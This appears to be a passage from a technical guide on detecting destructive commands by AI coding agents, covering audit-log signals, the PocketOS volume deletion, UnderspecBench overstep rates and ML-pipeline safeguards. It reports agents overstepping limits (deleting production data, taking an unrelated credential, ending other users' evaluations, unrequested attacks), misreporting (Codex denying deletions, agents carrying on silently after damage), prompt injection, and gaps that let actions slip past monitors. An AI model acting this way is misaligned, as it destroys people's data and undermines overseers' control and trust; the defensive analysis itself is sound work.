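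An alert that arrives after 12 minutes is too late to stop a nine-second deletion, but with the new 48-hour delay it leaves the engineer more than 47 hours to undo it. Platform alerts and delayed deletion therefore work much better together than either does alone. Without an alert, 48 hours is quite short. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, so even with the delay, the data could have been gone by Monday morning if nobody was watching.

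Other services give users longer to undo a deletion. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a machine-learning platform that keeps deleted items in a trash for 30 days, including those deleted through its API. Deleting a project cancels its running training jobs, so restoring the project presumably doesn't recover that work. Users can also empty the trash immediately, so a company would have to decide whether to let its agents do that.

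Delaying deletion protects the data but doesn't keep the service running. PocketOS's customers would still have been without their bookings until somebody noticed and restored the volume. Storage also costs money until it is deleted, and a company that must erase personal data by a deadline needs some way to shorten the delay.

### What checkpoints can't replace

Most of these checks apply to changes, but an agent can also do harm without changing anything. Kubernetes doesn't run admission checks on read-only requests, and auto mode's classifier doesn't check file reads. Skipping reads is sensible for preventing deletions, but if an agent prints a password or a table of customer records, no backup or delay can undo the exposure. The company then has to replace the password or tell the customers, and it can learn exactly what the agent read only from the audit log or the session record.

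Checkpoints also evaluate actions one at a time. With a limit of 30 per plan, three plans that each score 20 all pass, although together they score 60. A series of small changes to network settings can leave a system exposed even though each one looked reasonable to whoever approved it. The checkpoint can also weaken gradually. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Noticing this kind of drift requires reviewing weeks of records.

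Records also show whether commands are bypassing a checkpoint. Elastic's current alert for deleted databases leaves out deletions by Terraform and by Pulumi, another infrastructure-as-code tool, presumably because most of those are planned. The exclusion makes sense in a company where every Terraform run goes through an inspected plan. But Grigorev's agent ran Terraform on a laptop with no such inspection, and the alert wouldn't have fired. A company could remove the exclusion for production and compare each Terraform deletion in the log with the plans its pipeline approved. A deletion without a matching plan would mean that a person or agent had run Terraform outside the pipeline.

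Finally, a company needs records of ordinary work to decide which permissions an agent should lose. AWS warns that developers tend to add permissions as an agent gains new tools and rarely remove the old ones, so an agent that began with read-only access can end up able to delete resources across several services. A checkpoint's list of refused commands shows only what the agent tried and failed to do, so to find unused permissions, the security team has to compare the role's permissions with a few months of its requests in the audit log. The team should be careful about removing permissions for rare jobs, such as restoring a backup, because these may not appear in the log until somebody needs them.

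## Which signals show that a command is destructive, and what they say about intent

Alerts, reviewing models and checkpoints all have to pick out a few dangerous commands from many harmless ones. A company has to decide what it is looking for before it chooses signals, because "destructive" can describe either a command's effect or the purpose behind it.

A command is destructive if its effect is hard or impossible to undo, whatever the reason for issuing it. Destructive intent means that the agent, or whoever instructed it, meant to cause the damage. Either can occur without the other. Alexey Grigorev's `terraform destroy` deleted a production database that everyone involved wanted to keep. The prompt planted in Amazon Q contained destructive instructions but deleted nothing. Engineers also delete things on purpose every day, so a destructive command may be exactly what somebody asked for.

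An engineer can usually work out a command's effect from the command and the state of the resource, but has to infer the intent behind it, often from much weaker evidence. It therefore helps to treat data loss as a problem in its own right, as OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex does in a separate section on avoiding data-destructive actions.

### Signals in the command

The easiest signal to check is an irreversible verb. These two AWS commands differ by one word:

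```
aws ec2 stop-instances --instance-ids i-0a1b2c3d
aws ec2 terminate-instances --instance-ids i-0a1b2c3d
```

`aws ec2 stop-instances` shuts down a server that an engineer can start again later, while `aws ec2 terminate-instances` deletes it permanently. A command's options can matter as much as its verb. Anyone who deletes a standard AWS database with `aws rds delete-db-instance` must either name a final snapshot or add `--skip-final-snapshot`, which can make the data loss permanent.

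A list of dangerous verbs also needs some that look harmless. `aws s3 sync` copies files into a storage bucket, but with `--delete` it also removes any files in the bucket that aren't in the source folder. A command that shortens a log's retention period deletes entries older than the new limit, even though it doesn't contain a word like "delete".

The same verb is more serious when it targets production. In `kubectl delete deployment checkout --context production`, the last option names the Kubernetes cluster. Without it, `kubectl` normally acts on whichever cluster the machine's settings point to, so the same command could delete a test program or the customers' checkout page. A rule that searches commands for "prod" would miss a command that omits the option, so it's safer to look up the target by its account number, its labels or a list of protected resources.

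Breadth is how much one command covers. `aws s3 rm s3://shop-exports --recursive` deletes every file in a bucket. `DELETE FROM bookings;` deletes every row in a database table because it has no condition, and a delete command with a wildcard such as `*` can empty a folder. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues recommend training agents to be more cautious about force-deletes and about recursive, cluster-wide or production-facing operations.

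Force flags are a weaker signal of destructive commands than they look. `git push --force` can overwrite colleagues' work, but `terraform apply -auto-approve` only skips a confirmation prompt, and pipelines use it because nobody is there to answer. Agents also often run `rm -rf`, a forced recursive deletion, on temporary folders. How much a command affects is most useful as a signal when combined with what it targets.

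### Signals around the command

Some commands do little visible damage at first but make later damage harder to repair or notice, or give a role the power to do more of it:

```
aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier orders --no-deletion-protection
aws rds delete-db-snapshot --db-snapshot-identifier orders-weekly
aws cloudtrail stop-logging --name company-trail
aws iam attach-role-policy --role-name deploy \
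    --policy-arn arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AdministratorAccess
```

In order, these commands turn off a database's deletion protection, delete a backup, stop a trail from recording, and give a role full control of the account. Each can have an ordinary purpose, although somebody planning to do damage would also want the backups and logs out of the way. An engineer who retires a database has to turn off its protection first. An agent told to cut the AWS bill may remove old snapshots and extra logging because they cost money. Developers were widening roles' permissions as a quick way past "access denied" errors long before they had agents.

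Mismatch with the task depends on the instruction as well as the command. `aws rds delete-db-instance` fits a request to remove last week's test database, but not a request to find out why the login page is slow. Of all the signals, this one comes closest to what a company wants to know, but it is also the hardest to turn into a rule, because tasks grow as the work proceeds. An agent investigating a slow login page might have good reason to restart a server that nobody mentioned.

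The use of a credential from outside the task is easier to define. If a developer gives an agent the profile `staging` and it runs `aws s3 ls --profile billing-admin`, it is using access that nobody gave it for this task, even though the command only lists buckets.

Some signals appear only in a sequence of actions. An agent might receive an access error, search the machine for another credential, and retry the request with it. Access errors and reads of configuration files are each routine, but the combination is more worrying because the access error may have been the only thing keeping the agent within its task. The sequence also gives an earlier warning than a rule for deletions, which can't fire until the agent has tried to delete something.

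The platform's audit log, the session record and a checkpoint before execution each have access to different signals.

| Signal | Audit log | Session record | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible verb | Yes, after the request | Yes, unless a script hides it | Yes, if the request passes through it |
| Production target | Yes, from the account or resource | Often only a name | Yes, with a lookup |
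| Breadth | As many separate entries, if data events are on | Yes, as a flag or wildcard | Yes, but often without the number of objects |
| Mismatch with the task | No | Yes | Only if it receives the instruction |
| Credential from outside the task | Which credential, but not where the agent got it | Yes, if the record includes file reads | Yes, if it knows which credential to expect |
| Removal of backups or protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
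| Reduced logging | Yes, including the request to stop | Yes | Yes |
| Widened permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access error, then a search for credentials | The error and the later request, but not the search | Yes | Only if it keeps a history |

A command's breadth can look very different in the session record and in CloudTrail. The recursive S3 deletion is one line in the session record, but CloudTrail logs a separate deletion for each file, perhaps 40,000 entries, and none of them contains the word "recursive". A rule in the harness can therefore look for the recursive flag, while a CloudTrail rule has to count deletions over a few minutes.

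Of the three sources, only the session record can cover every row, and only for commands that the harness captured in full. The audit log is better for the four rows about verbs, protection, logging and permissions, because those signals are names of API operations, which stay the same whichever program sent the request.

### PocketOS step by step

The PocketOS deletion is a good test of the list because it involved several signals at different times. A summary on Bubbles has the most complete timeline.

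| Step | Signal | Who could have noticed | Justified response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works on a routine task in staging | None | Nobody | None |
| It runs into a credential mismatch | An access problem | Someone with the session record | None yet |
| It decides to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume | Irreversible verb, mismatch with the task | Someone with the session record, if the model wrote the plan down | Alert |
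| It searches for a token and takes one from an unrelated file | Access problem, then a search for other credentials | Someone with the session record, or a sensor on the machine | Alert and pause |
| It sends the deletion request with that token | Irreversible verb, production target, outside credential, loss of backups | Railway, and someone with the session record | Block |

The agent's actions alone first justified an alert at the fourth step, when the agent took a token from a file unrelated to the task. The search by itself would be a poor trigger, because an agent with a credential problem should look at the staging configuration. A rule could flag any agent that, after an access error, reads a credential outside the project's listed files. It would fire before anyone knew that a deletion was coming.

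If the agent wrote down its decision to delete a volume before it started searching, an alert was justified one step earlier. Whether it did so is less certain. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises treating the details with caution because some come from the chatbot's own account.

By the last step there were plenty of signals but little time to act on them. The request, as reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, consists of the operation `volumeDelete` and an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`. The identifier doesn't mark the volume as production. Railway could have looked up the environment, but according to the database, its API neither checked it nor asked for confirmation. The operation name alone would have been enough to trigger a rule that held every volume deletion until somebody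 confirmed it.

The deletion may have followed the token search within seconds, so an alert to an engineer at the fourth step might still have come too late. Pausing the agent automatically and then alerting her would have been much safer, and a false alarm would have caused only a short delay in staging.

### How often agents guess

The PocketOS case involved a suspicious search, but many harmful commands may come with no such signal. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji et al., July 2026) suggests this with UnderspecBench, a test set for studying what agents do when a harmless request leaves out something important.

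The set has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting stale code branches, restarting a deployment or archiving a failed model checkpoint. Each family is based on a real incident, a published vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. The researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction for each family and then varied three things:

- Intent clarity has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one with hints of a production setting.
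- Target certainty also has four levels, from a unique full name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius has two levels, a contained setting and a shared or production one.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 69 × 32 = 2,208 prompts. Only the wording changes between versions, while the files, tools and correct action stay the same, so the researchers can attribute differences in behaviour to the wording.

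The agents ran in isolated containers with confirmations switched off. They used real programs where these were light enough, and realistic imitations of heavier ones such as `kubectl`. After each run, a program rather than a language model determined whether the agent had done damage. It compared the environment before and after the run, including files, command logs and effects on services, and checked the changes against a list of objects the agent was supposed to change and a list of objects it had to leave alone.

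Ji and colleagues distinguish two kinds of overstep, and a run could involve both. In a "wrong target" overstep, the agent acted on an object other than the intended one. In an "over-scope" overstep, it did more than the task required, for instance by using a command that was too broad or too destructive, even if it also hit the right object. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action and nothing else.

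The study tested five combinations of harness and model. The fourth results column is the overstep rate divided by the share of runs in which the agent acted.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, runs with action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
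| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Agents overstepped in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs, and in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs in which they acted. The study's abstract gives the higher range without stating that it covers only runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate across all runs, but it also acted far more often than the others. Among runs in which the agent acted, the Codex harness with Codex-5.1-mini had the highest rate.

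How vaguely the instruction identified the target made by far the largest difference. When it gave the object's full name, 67.9 percent of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes, compared with 8.6 percent when the reference was vaguest. The share of these runs with a wrong target rose from 9.6 to 75.1 percent. The agents could use the tools well enough, but they picked a plausible object they found nearby and went ahead without checking.

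Vague wording about the action had a smaller effect, reducing safe successes from 50.9 to 29.4 percent. Even when the target was fully named, agents acted unsafely in nearly a third of runs, so naming the exact target helps a great deal but doesn't prevent every unsafe action.

Blast radius had little effect on whether the agents acted, which they did in 65.5 percent of runs in the contained setting and 64.0 percent in the shared or production one. The quality of their actions was also almost the same. This result calls for caution because only the wording of the request changed. An agent that inspected the environment would have found the same files and services in both versions, and might reasonably have given them more weight than a phrase in the request. The researchers also point out that two levels make a weaker contrast than four.

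The results were worst for the kinds of task closest to cloud operations. Over-scope rates were 59.8 percent for deployment and traffic and 77.2 percent for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 14.4 to 37.6 percent for other categories. Ji and colleagues think this is because a change to routing or quotas goes through a mechanism that many systems share, whereas deleting a branch affects one object. The infrastructure percentage is based on a small number of task families. The task list has seven, but the discussion of limitations mentions only three. The total of 69 is correct only with seven, so three is probably a mistake.

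These rates don't predict how often agents make mistakes in real work, because most of the prompts were deliberately vague and a real user might have answered a question or refused a command. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models, much less capable than the strongest ones now available. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic tests of browsing and office work. This is OpenAI's own measurement on different tasks, so it suggests improvement but doesn't show how Astra would do on UnderspecBench.

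### Why signs of intent miss guesses

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete one of two similar databases, and the agent guesses wrong about which one she means. It uses the credential she gave it, runs a command that fits the task, and leaves the logs, backups and permissions alone. A monitor that checks only for signs of harmful intent would miss the deletion, because the agent meant no harm. If much of the damage that agents do comes from guesses like this, a company has to base its alerts on the effects of commands, even if it is mainly worried about malice.

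UnderspecBench suggests another signal, whether the instruction names the exact target of the command. Before the command runs, a program could check whether the developer's message contains the database's identifier. If it does, the agent probably isn't guessing about the target. If it doesn't, and several objects fit the description, the harness could stop and ask the developer which one she meant.

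This check would also produce false alarms. A user can clearly tell an agent to delete all snapshots older than 90 days without naming them, so the check would have to accept such a rule and test each snapshot's age. Ji and colleagues studied how agents behave but did not test how well such a check works, so a company should try it on past sessions first.

How often a model asks questions also depends on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8 percent of runs under Codex but only 10.5 percent under OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier because it has a specific tool for it, but they didn't test this separately.

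The result on blast radius also applies to investigations. In this test, the agents were about as willing to act when a mistake would have been serious as when it would have been minor. The size of a loss is therefore poor evidence of what an agent intended, though people tend to assume that a drastic act was deliberate.

### Reading intent from a log

Investigators infer intent from audit logs, sometimes with good reason. In a guide to CloudTrail investigations, AWS works through a case in which somebody used a role from another account to list a company's storage buckets at 14:31:22. Three seconds later, the same session listed the files in one bucket. At 14:45 it deleted three of them within 13 seconds: a financial report, a database of customers' personal details and a backup of the production database.

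AWS concludes that the deletions were deliberate and planned. It points out that the person looked before deleting, chose the three most valuable files instead of everything, and deleted them six or seven seconds apart, which suggests a script. The session also had the misleading name `dev-migration-script`.

Most of this evidence would look the same if an agent were doing legitimate work. An agent told to remove three outdated exports would also list the bucket first. It might then wait several minutes for the user's approval and delete the files a few seconds apart with the same command-line program. The harness might well have given the session a name like `dev-migration-script`. A baseline of the agent's normal behavior would help, but regular timing alone doesn't indicate a plan when every command comes from a program.

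In AWS's case, the investigators found stronger evidence in the company's deployment records and the S3 access log. They compared the session's name and source address with the deployment records and found that nobody had authorised a migration. For an agent, the equivalent of those records is the instruction in the session record. The S3 access log showed that the person had copied two of the files before deleting them. Copying can be a sensible precaution, so an investigator would need to check whether the copies went to the company's own storage or to somebody else's.

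The copies also show the risk of relying on one log. The S3 access log that AWS includes with its account records both copies during a 14-minute period in which, according to AWS, CloudTrail recorded nothing further from the session. AWS infers from this gap that the person was preparing. But a quiet period in one log may only mean that the log doesn't cover that type of activity.

### Instructions planted by outsiders

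Sometimes a person intends the damage and may use prompt injection to cause it. Prompt injection means giving a language model instructions meant to override the ones it is supposed to follow. The user can type these instructions (direct injection), or an outsider can put them in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a document (indirect injection). In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha (2026) explains that the model may treat such outside text as part of its prompt when the harness doesn't clearly separate instructions from other content.

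When an agent acts on planted text, intent is harder to judge because the agent can cause damage while doing what it takes to be its job. The aim belongs to whoever planted the text. To find that text, an auditor has to trace the command back through the session record. If deletion is first mentioned in a page the agent had just read, and the user never mentioned it, the page is the likely source. The session record must therefore label the source of each piece of text.

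A mismatch between the command and the task is the most useful signal here, since planted instructions usually direct the agent to do something the user didn't request. But it can't distinguish an injected deletion from a mistaken one, because both fall outside the request. The company wants to stop the command either way, but it later needs to know the cause to decide whether to rewrite a vague instruction or look for an intruder.

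Models have become harder to mislead in this way, at least on their developers' own tests. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent with GPT-6 Astra, cutting failures from about 377 to 21 in every 10,000. OpenAI generated the training and test attacks with the same automated approach, so the model may do worse against unfamiliar attacks. Dehghantanha recommends building systems assuming that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The tampering with Amazon Q, where the instruction arrived in the agent's own software, supports that advice.

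An agent can also attack without being asked to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unrequested attacks on other people's software in simulations. It completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). However, the tests ran without the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the model may have recognised the simulation.

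### What rare events do to alerts

Even a good signal produces mostly false alerts if what it detects is rare enough. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 commands a day, and 10 of them are destructive in a way nobody wanted. A detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest, which is about the false-alarm rate Anthropic measured for its classifier. Each day, it would correctly flag 9 commands and wrongly flag about 500.

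| | Commands | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted and destructive | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Everything else | 99,990 | 0.5% | About 500 |

The team gets about 509 alerts a day, of which 9 are real, or about one in 57. At five minutes each, checking them all would take more than 42 hours a day. The team would soon start closing alerts without reading them, much as users click through permission prompts.

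Catching the tenth command would only raise the real alerts from 9 to 10 and leave the 500 false ones in place. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, or one in 11,000 harmless commands.

Giving the detector fewer commands to check is easier. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 commands use an irreversible verb on a protected resource, and that these include all 10 unwanted ones. At the same error rates, the detector would produce 9 real alerts and only two or three false ones. The false-alarm rate will be higher in this group, because its harmless commands look more dangerous than most. At 10 percent, the detector would produce 49 false alerts, but a team could still read all 58 alerts, and nearly one in six would be real.

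This narrowing also means that the detector never examines an unwanted command outside the group. The company can look for such commands by having somebody read a small random sample of the remaining commands each week.

Intent is even harder to detect, because deliberate damage is rarer. If one of the ten unwanted commands each day were deliberate, a detector for intent with the original error rates would produce, on average, less than one real alert a day and the same 500 false ones. After a real alert, the team would still have to work out whether the agent, the user or an outsider had intended the damage.

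Some signals that only suggest harmful intent can still justify paging someone immediately if innocent uses are rare. Agents delete folders recursively thousands of times a day, but they have little reason to stop a production audit trail. If that happens twice a month, an engineer can investigate both cases, and it doesn't matter much if both were attempts to save money on logs.

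## Datasets, checkpoints and model registries: what changes in machine-learning pipelines

A machine-learning pipeline has databases and servers like any other, but it also depends on resources that ordinary software doesn't have. Training data is the set of examples a model learns from. A feature store holds inputs that the pipeline has already calculated, such as a customer's purchases in the past month, for use in both training and live predictions. In machine learning, a checkpoint is a saved state of a model partway through training, from which a team can resume, rather than a check on commands.

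A model registry lists the trained versions of a model and records which one is in production. A serving endpoint is the address where other programs send requests for predictions. Training and serving run on accelerators, mostly GPUs, and the cloud provider sets a quota on how many an account can use at once.

| Resource | Cost of losing it | Cost of a change nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Collecting it again, which may be impossible if people labelled it by hand | The next model learns from wrong examples |
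| Feature store | Live predictions fail or fall back on default values | Predictions change at once, and the next model learns from the same errors |
| Checkpoint | The computing time since the last surviving one | Training resumes from a wrong state |
| Model registry | The model files may survive, but nobody can be sure which is which | The next deployment uses the wrong model |
| Serving endpoint | An outage, usually short if the model still exists | Customers get the wrong model's predictions, with no error message |
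| Accelerator quota | Other jobs wait | A lowered limit blocks the next large job |

A deletion usually causes an error the next time a program needs the resource, but an alteration often doesn't, so the alterations in the right-hand column can do more damage.

Deleting one checkpoint can destroy many hours of training. In *The Day My AI Editor Went Silent*, a programmer describes losing 39 hours of continuous training after manually deleting a checkpoint while removing old working copies of a project. An agent doing the same cleanup could easily have made the same mistake.

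### Few documented cases

There is little public evidence of agents damaging datasets, checkpoints or model registries. The most direct case is *My AI coding assistant deleted my production model* (2026), a post by the founder of a computer-vision company. The founder told Codex to "clean up the tree", and Codex deleted the file containing the production face-detection model, which had taken months to build and had no backup. Codex at first denied deleting anything. The founder then had Claude Code search the session logs, and it found 47 `rm -rf` commands issued between August and November. This is one person's account and appears to be unconfirmed. If it is accurate, the logs had contained evidence of the deletions for months before anyone checked them.

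Requests to clean up seem risky in general. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, attributes 100 of its cases, or 22.9 percent, to wording about a clean or tidy result. The researchers looked for harmless requests that lead to harm, so this figure doesn't measure how common the problem is in ordinary use.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a related mistake. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model ended all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Because the researcher had asked for one evaluation to be ended, a monitor would have had to detect that the command covered others as well.

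Broader studies provide only a little evidence about machine-learning pipelines. UnderspecBench includes tasks on checkpoints and datasets, but Ji and colleagues combine them with other operations tasks in their main results. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 253 reported incidents from all uses of agents. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent carried out its task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a database shared with the live site. A paused training run in a list of failed ones is the same kind of hazard.

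### Why deletion alerts fit badly

Training programs delete checkpoints all day because keeping them all would take too much storage. For example, if a model has 7 billion parameters and each checkpoint uses 12 bytes per parameter to store the model and the running averages needed to resume training, one checkpoint takes up 84 gigabytes. Hourly checkpoints for a week would take up about 14 terabytes, so the program keeps only the latest few. Twenty such runs delete about 480 checkpoints a day. If each checkpoint consists of 16 files, that is about 7,680 file deletions a day in normal operation.

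An alert on deletions also misses overwrites. When an agent replaces a dataset with a damaged version, S3 logs a `PutObject` request, just as it does for a new file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, and found that overwriting was slightly more common than deletion, which was at 39 percent. In 68 percent of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so a team can't count on the agent to report the damage.

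Promoting a model version marks it for production use and deletes nothing. If an agent promotes a version that wrongly rejects loan applications, the log may contain only successful requests.

The damage can also take months to appear. Suppose that in March an agent fixes a bank's failing data job by replacing missing incomes with zeros. The bank trains its next model on that data in June and notices strange decisions from the model in July. CloudTrail's free event history covers only management events from the past 90 days, so to find the change the bank would need a trail that had been recording data events since March.

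Inspecting training data may not reveal that a model will learn unsafe behavior from it. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes an agent's unsafe deletion behavior passing to a second model trained on the agent's records, even though the researchers had instructed a filtering model to reject any plan that hinted at deletion.

Some damage to a model shows up only in its predictions. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports data capture for inference workloads* (2026) describes an optional feature that saves an endpoint's traffic to S3. A team can use it to compare predictions from before and after a change, but only if the feature was on before the change. The team can save just a sample of the traffic, though a small sample could miss an error that affects few customers.

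### What the platforms record

SageMaker is AWS's machine-learning service, and Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, is Google's. As with other services on these clouds, AWS's data events and Google's Data Access log are off until the customer turns them on. MLflow, an open-source program for tracking training runs and model versions, can send a notification to a web address when certain things happen.

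| Action | SageMaker and S3 | Google Agent Platform and Cloud Storage | MLflow notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a registered model version | Logged by default | Logged by default | None listed |
| Promote a version | Logged by default | Logged by default | Sent when someone creates an alias |
| Put a model on an endpoint | Logged by default | Logged by default | None listed |
| Change values in a feature store | Data events | Data Access log | Not applicable |
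| Delete or overwrite a checkpoint file | S3 data events | Data Access log | None listed |
| Request a prediction | Data events, without the request's content | Data Access log | Not applicable |

Even with data events on, CloudTrail entries can leave out the data that was written. The sample entry in AWS's *Logging Feature Store operations by using Amazon CloudTrail* shows a `PutRecord` request and the name of the feature group, but not the record or its new value. An auditor could tell from it that a role had written to the group, but not whether the role had replaced a customer's income with zero. The team would need an earlier copy of the data or the agent's session record to find out.

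AWS customers can limit the cost of logging activity on checkpoints and datasets by recording only writes to a chosen bucket or folder. S3's directory buckets, a faster kind of storage, are a separate resource type that the customer has to add to the logging settings. If checkpoints are on a disk attached to the training machine, deleting them with `rm` sends no request to AWS, so only the session record or a sensor on that machine can show the deletion.

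Agents that work in SageMaker Studio, a shared workspace for data scientists, may also be hard to identify. AWS's *Logging and monitoring* explains that CloudTrail records the execution role by default. If several people use the same role, the company can add each user's name with the `sourceIdentity` setting, but this doesn't work in a shared space, where every action appears under the space's identifier.

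Google always logs `endpoints.deployModel`, which puts a model on an endpoint, and `models.mergeVersionAliases`, which can change the version that a label such as "default" refers to. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* places imports of feature values in the Data Access log, which is off by default. The same page lists `indexes.delete`, which deletes a search index, among operations that only read configuration, and those also go in the Data Access log. That may be an error in the documentation, but if it's correct, index deletions aren't logged by default either. A team could check by deleting a test index.

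MLflow's *Webhooks* lists notifications for new models, new versions, tags and aliases (labels such as `champion` that can tell a serving program which version to load), but none for deleting a model or version. The fields it describes don't include the user who made the change, and in MLflow's code, the fields for a newly registered model are just its name, tags and description. MLflow calls the feature experimental and supports it only with a SQL database. A team that depends on MLflow should also save a list of its registered versions every night and compare it with the previous night's. This would catch a deletion within a day, but the team would have to check the server's logs to find out who was responsible.

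### Signals for machine-learning pipelines

The following signals are based on how these platforms work, and there seems to be no published test of them. A team should try them on a few weeks of old logs before using them to page anyone.

Deleting a run's last good checkpoint should trigger an alert, even if thousands of other deletions don't. Recent checkpoints aren't necessarily good, because training can go wrong and keep saving useless ones for hours. A rule that keeps only the newest three would then delete the last good one. To identify good checkpoints, the pipeline could load each one, test it briefly, and record the result. When a deletion appears in the S3 log, the alert program would check whether the run has another checkpoint that passed.

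After every approved job, the pipeline can save a hash, or fingerprint, of the dataset's contents. A second program recalculates the hash each night. If the hash has changed and no approved job wrote to the dataset, somebody should investigate before the next training run. Large datasets can take a long time to hash, so a team might hash each file separately, combine the results, and rehash only the files with a new modification time.

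A promotion without an evaluation is easier to detect. For each promotion, a program looks for an evaluation of that exact version that meets the team's standard. A separate job should run the evaluation under a role that the agent can't use, so that the agent can't fill in a missing result itself. An urgent return to an earlier version would pass as long as that version's evaluation is still on file.

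Detecting an unregistered model on a SageMaker endpoint takes several steps. In AWS's sample, the `CreateEndpoint` entry names a configuration but not a model. A monitoring program has to look up the configuration to find the model's name, and then find the `CreateModel` entry. SageMaker can create a model from a registry version or directly from a container image and a model file, and the sample shows only an image. The check should also cover `UpdateEndpoint`, which switches a running endpoint to a new configuration.

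Accelerator use is unexplained when machines are busy but no approved job accounts for them. The cause could be an agent repeatedly restarting a failed job, or an experiment that someone forgot to register. A team can look for such use by comparing near real-time metrics from AWS with its list of jobs. Automatic tuning will cause false alarms if the comparison requires a separate request for each job, because a single tuning request starts many training jobs. CloudTrail records these follow-on events with the type `AwsServiceEvent` instead of `AwsApiCall`, so the monitoring program can link them to the tuning job.

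### Telling a failed run from a paused one

Suppose a research team tells an agent to delete the checkpoints of failed runs because storage is nearly full. The bucket has a folder for each run. The agent finds several folders with no finished model and no new files for two weeks, and infers that those runs failed. But one of the folders belongs to run 42, which the team paused to free its GPUs for a colleague.

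SageMaker's job status helps but isn't enough to determine whether a job's owner plans to resume it. There is no "Paused" status, so a paused job appears as `Stopped`. A job whose machine broke down may appear as `Failed` even if the owner plans to resume it. The check therefore needs the owner to state their plans. EventBridge can react when a training job's status changes, so a program could ask the owner for a decision as soon as a job fails or stops, and save the answer in a list of runs.

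The check returns the reasons to keep a folder, and an empty list means that the agent may delete it:

```python
def reasons_to_keep(run, jobs, registered_files):
    folder = run["folder"]      # such as "s3://lab-runs/run-42/"
    mine = [j for j in jobs if j["checkpoint_folder"] == folder]
    if not mine:
        return ["no training job found for this folder"]
    last = max(mine, key=lambda j: j["created"])
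    reasons = []
    if last["status"] != "Failed":
        reasons.append(f"last job is {last['status']}, not Failed")
    if run.get("decision") != "abandoned":
        reasons.append("the owner has not abandoned this run")
    if any(f.startswith(folder) for f in registered_files):
        reasons.append("a registered model uses a file in this folder")
    return reasons
```

The code checks the most recent job because a resumed run is a new job that uses the same folder. The folder name ends with a slash because, without it, a registered model from run 42 would also protect run 4.

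| Run | Last job | Owner's decision | Registered model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Failed | Abandoned | None | Delete |
| 42 | Stopped | Paused | None | Keep |
| 43 | Failed | No answer yet | None | Keep and ask the owner |
| 44 | Failed | Abandoned | Made from an early checkpoint | Keep |

The agent shouldn't be able to skip the check, so its role should have no permission to delete or overwrite files in the bucket. A small tool with its own role should run the check and remove the folder. When the tool refuses, the wording of its reply may affect what the agent tries next. Wang and colleagues found that adding a warning about the hazard and its consequence after each tool output reduced harm in all five models they tested, to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83 to 98 percent across the models. So the tool's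 refusal should explain that run 42 is paused and that deleting the folder would lose, say, 200 hours of training.

An owner can change her mind after the check, so the tool should move the folder to a separate bucket that deletes its contents after two weeks. S3 can keep old versions of every file in the original bucket, but that would include the checkpoints that training programs routinely delete. At 480 a day and 84 gigabytes each, two weeks of those would take up about 564 terabytes. Three leftover checkpoints from run 41 would take up 252 gigabytes in the separate bucket.

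## How monitoring an agent differs from monitoring a human operator

Security teams have long monitored people with access to production, and most companies will start by monitoring agents with the same tools. Those tools use four main methods, each of which relies on something that is usually true of people.

| Method | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account | Each operator signs in under her own name | One person acts behind each name |
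| Recorded privileged session | An operator with high permissions connects through a relay that saves her screen or keystrokes | A reviewer can follow the work |
| Behavioural baseline | A program learns each operator's habits and flags departures from them | Habits change slowly, and harmful acts look unusual |
| Insider-threat programme | Staff look for employees who may steal data or sabotage systems | Harm has a motive, and the motive leaves signs |

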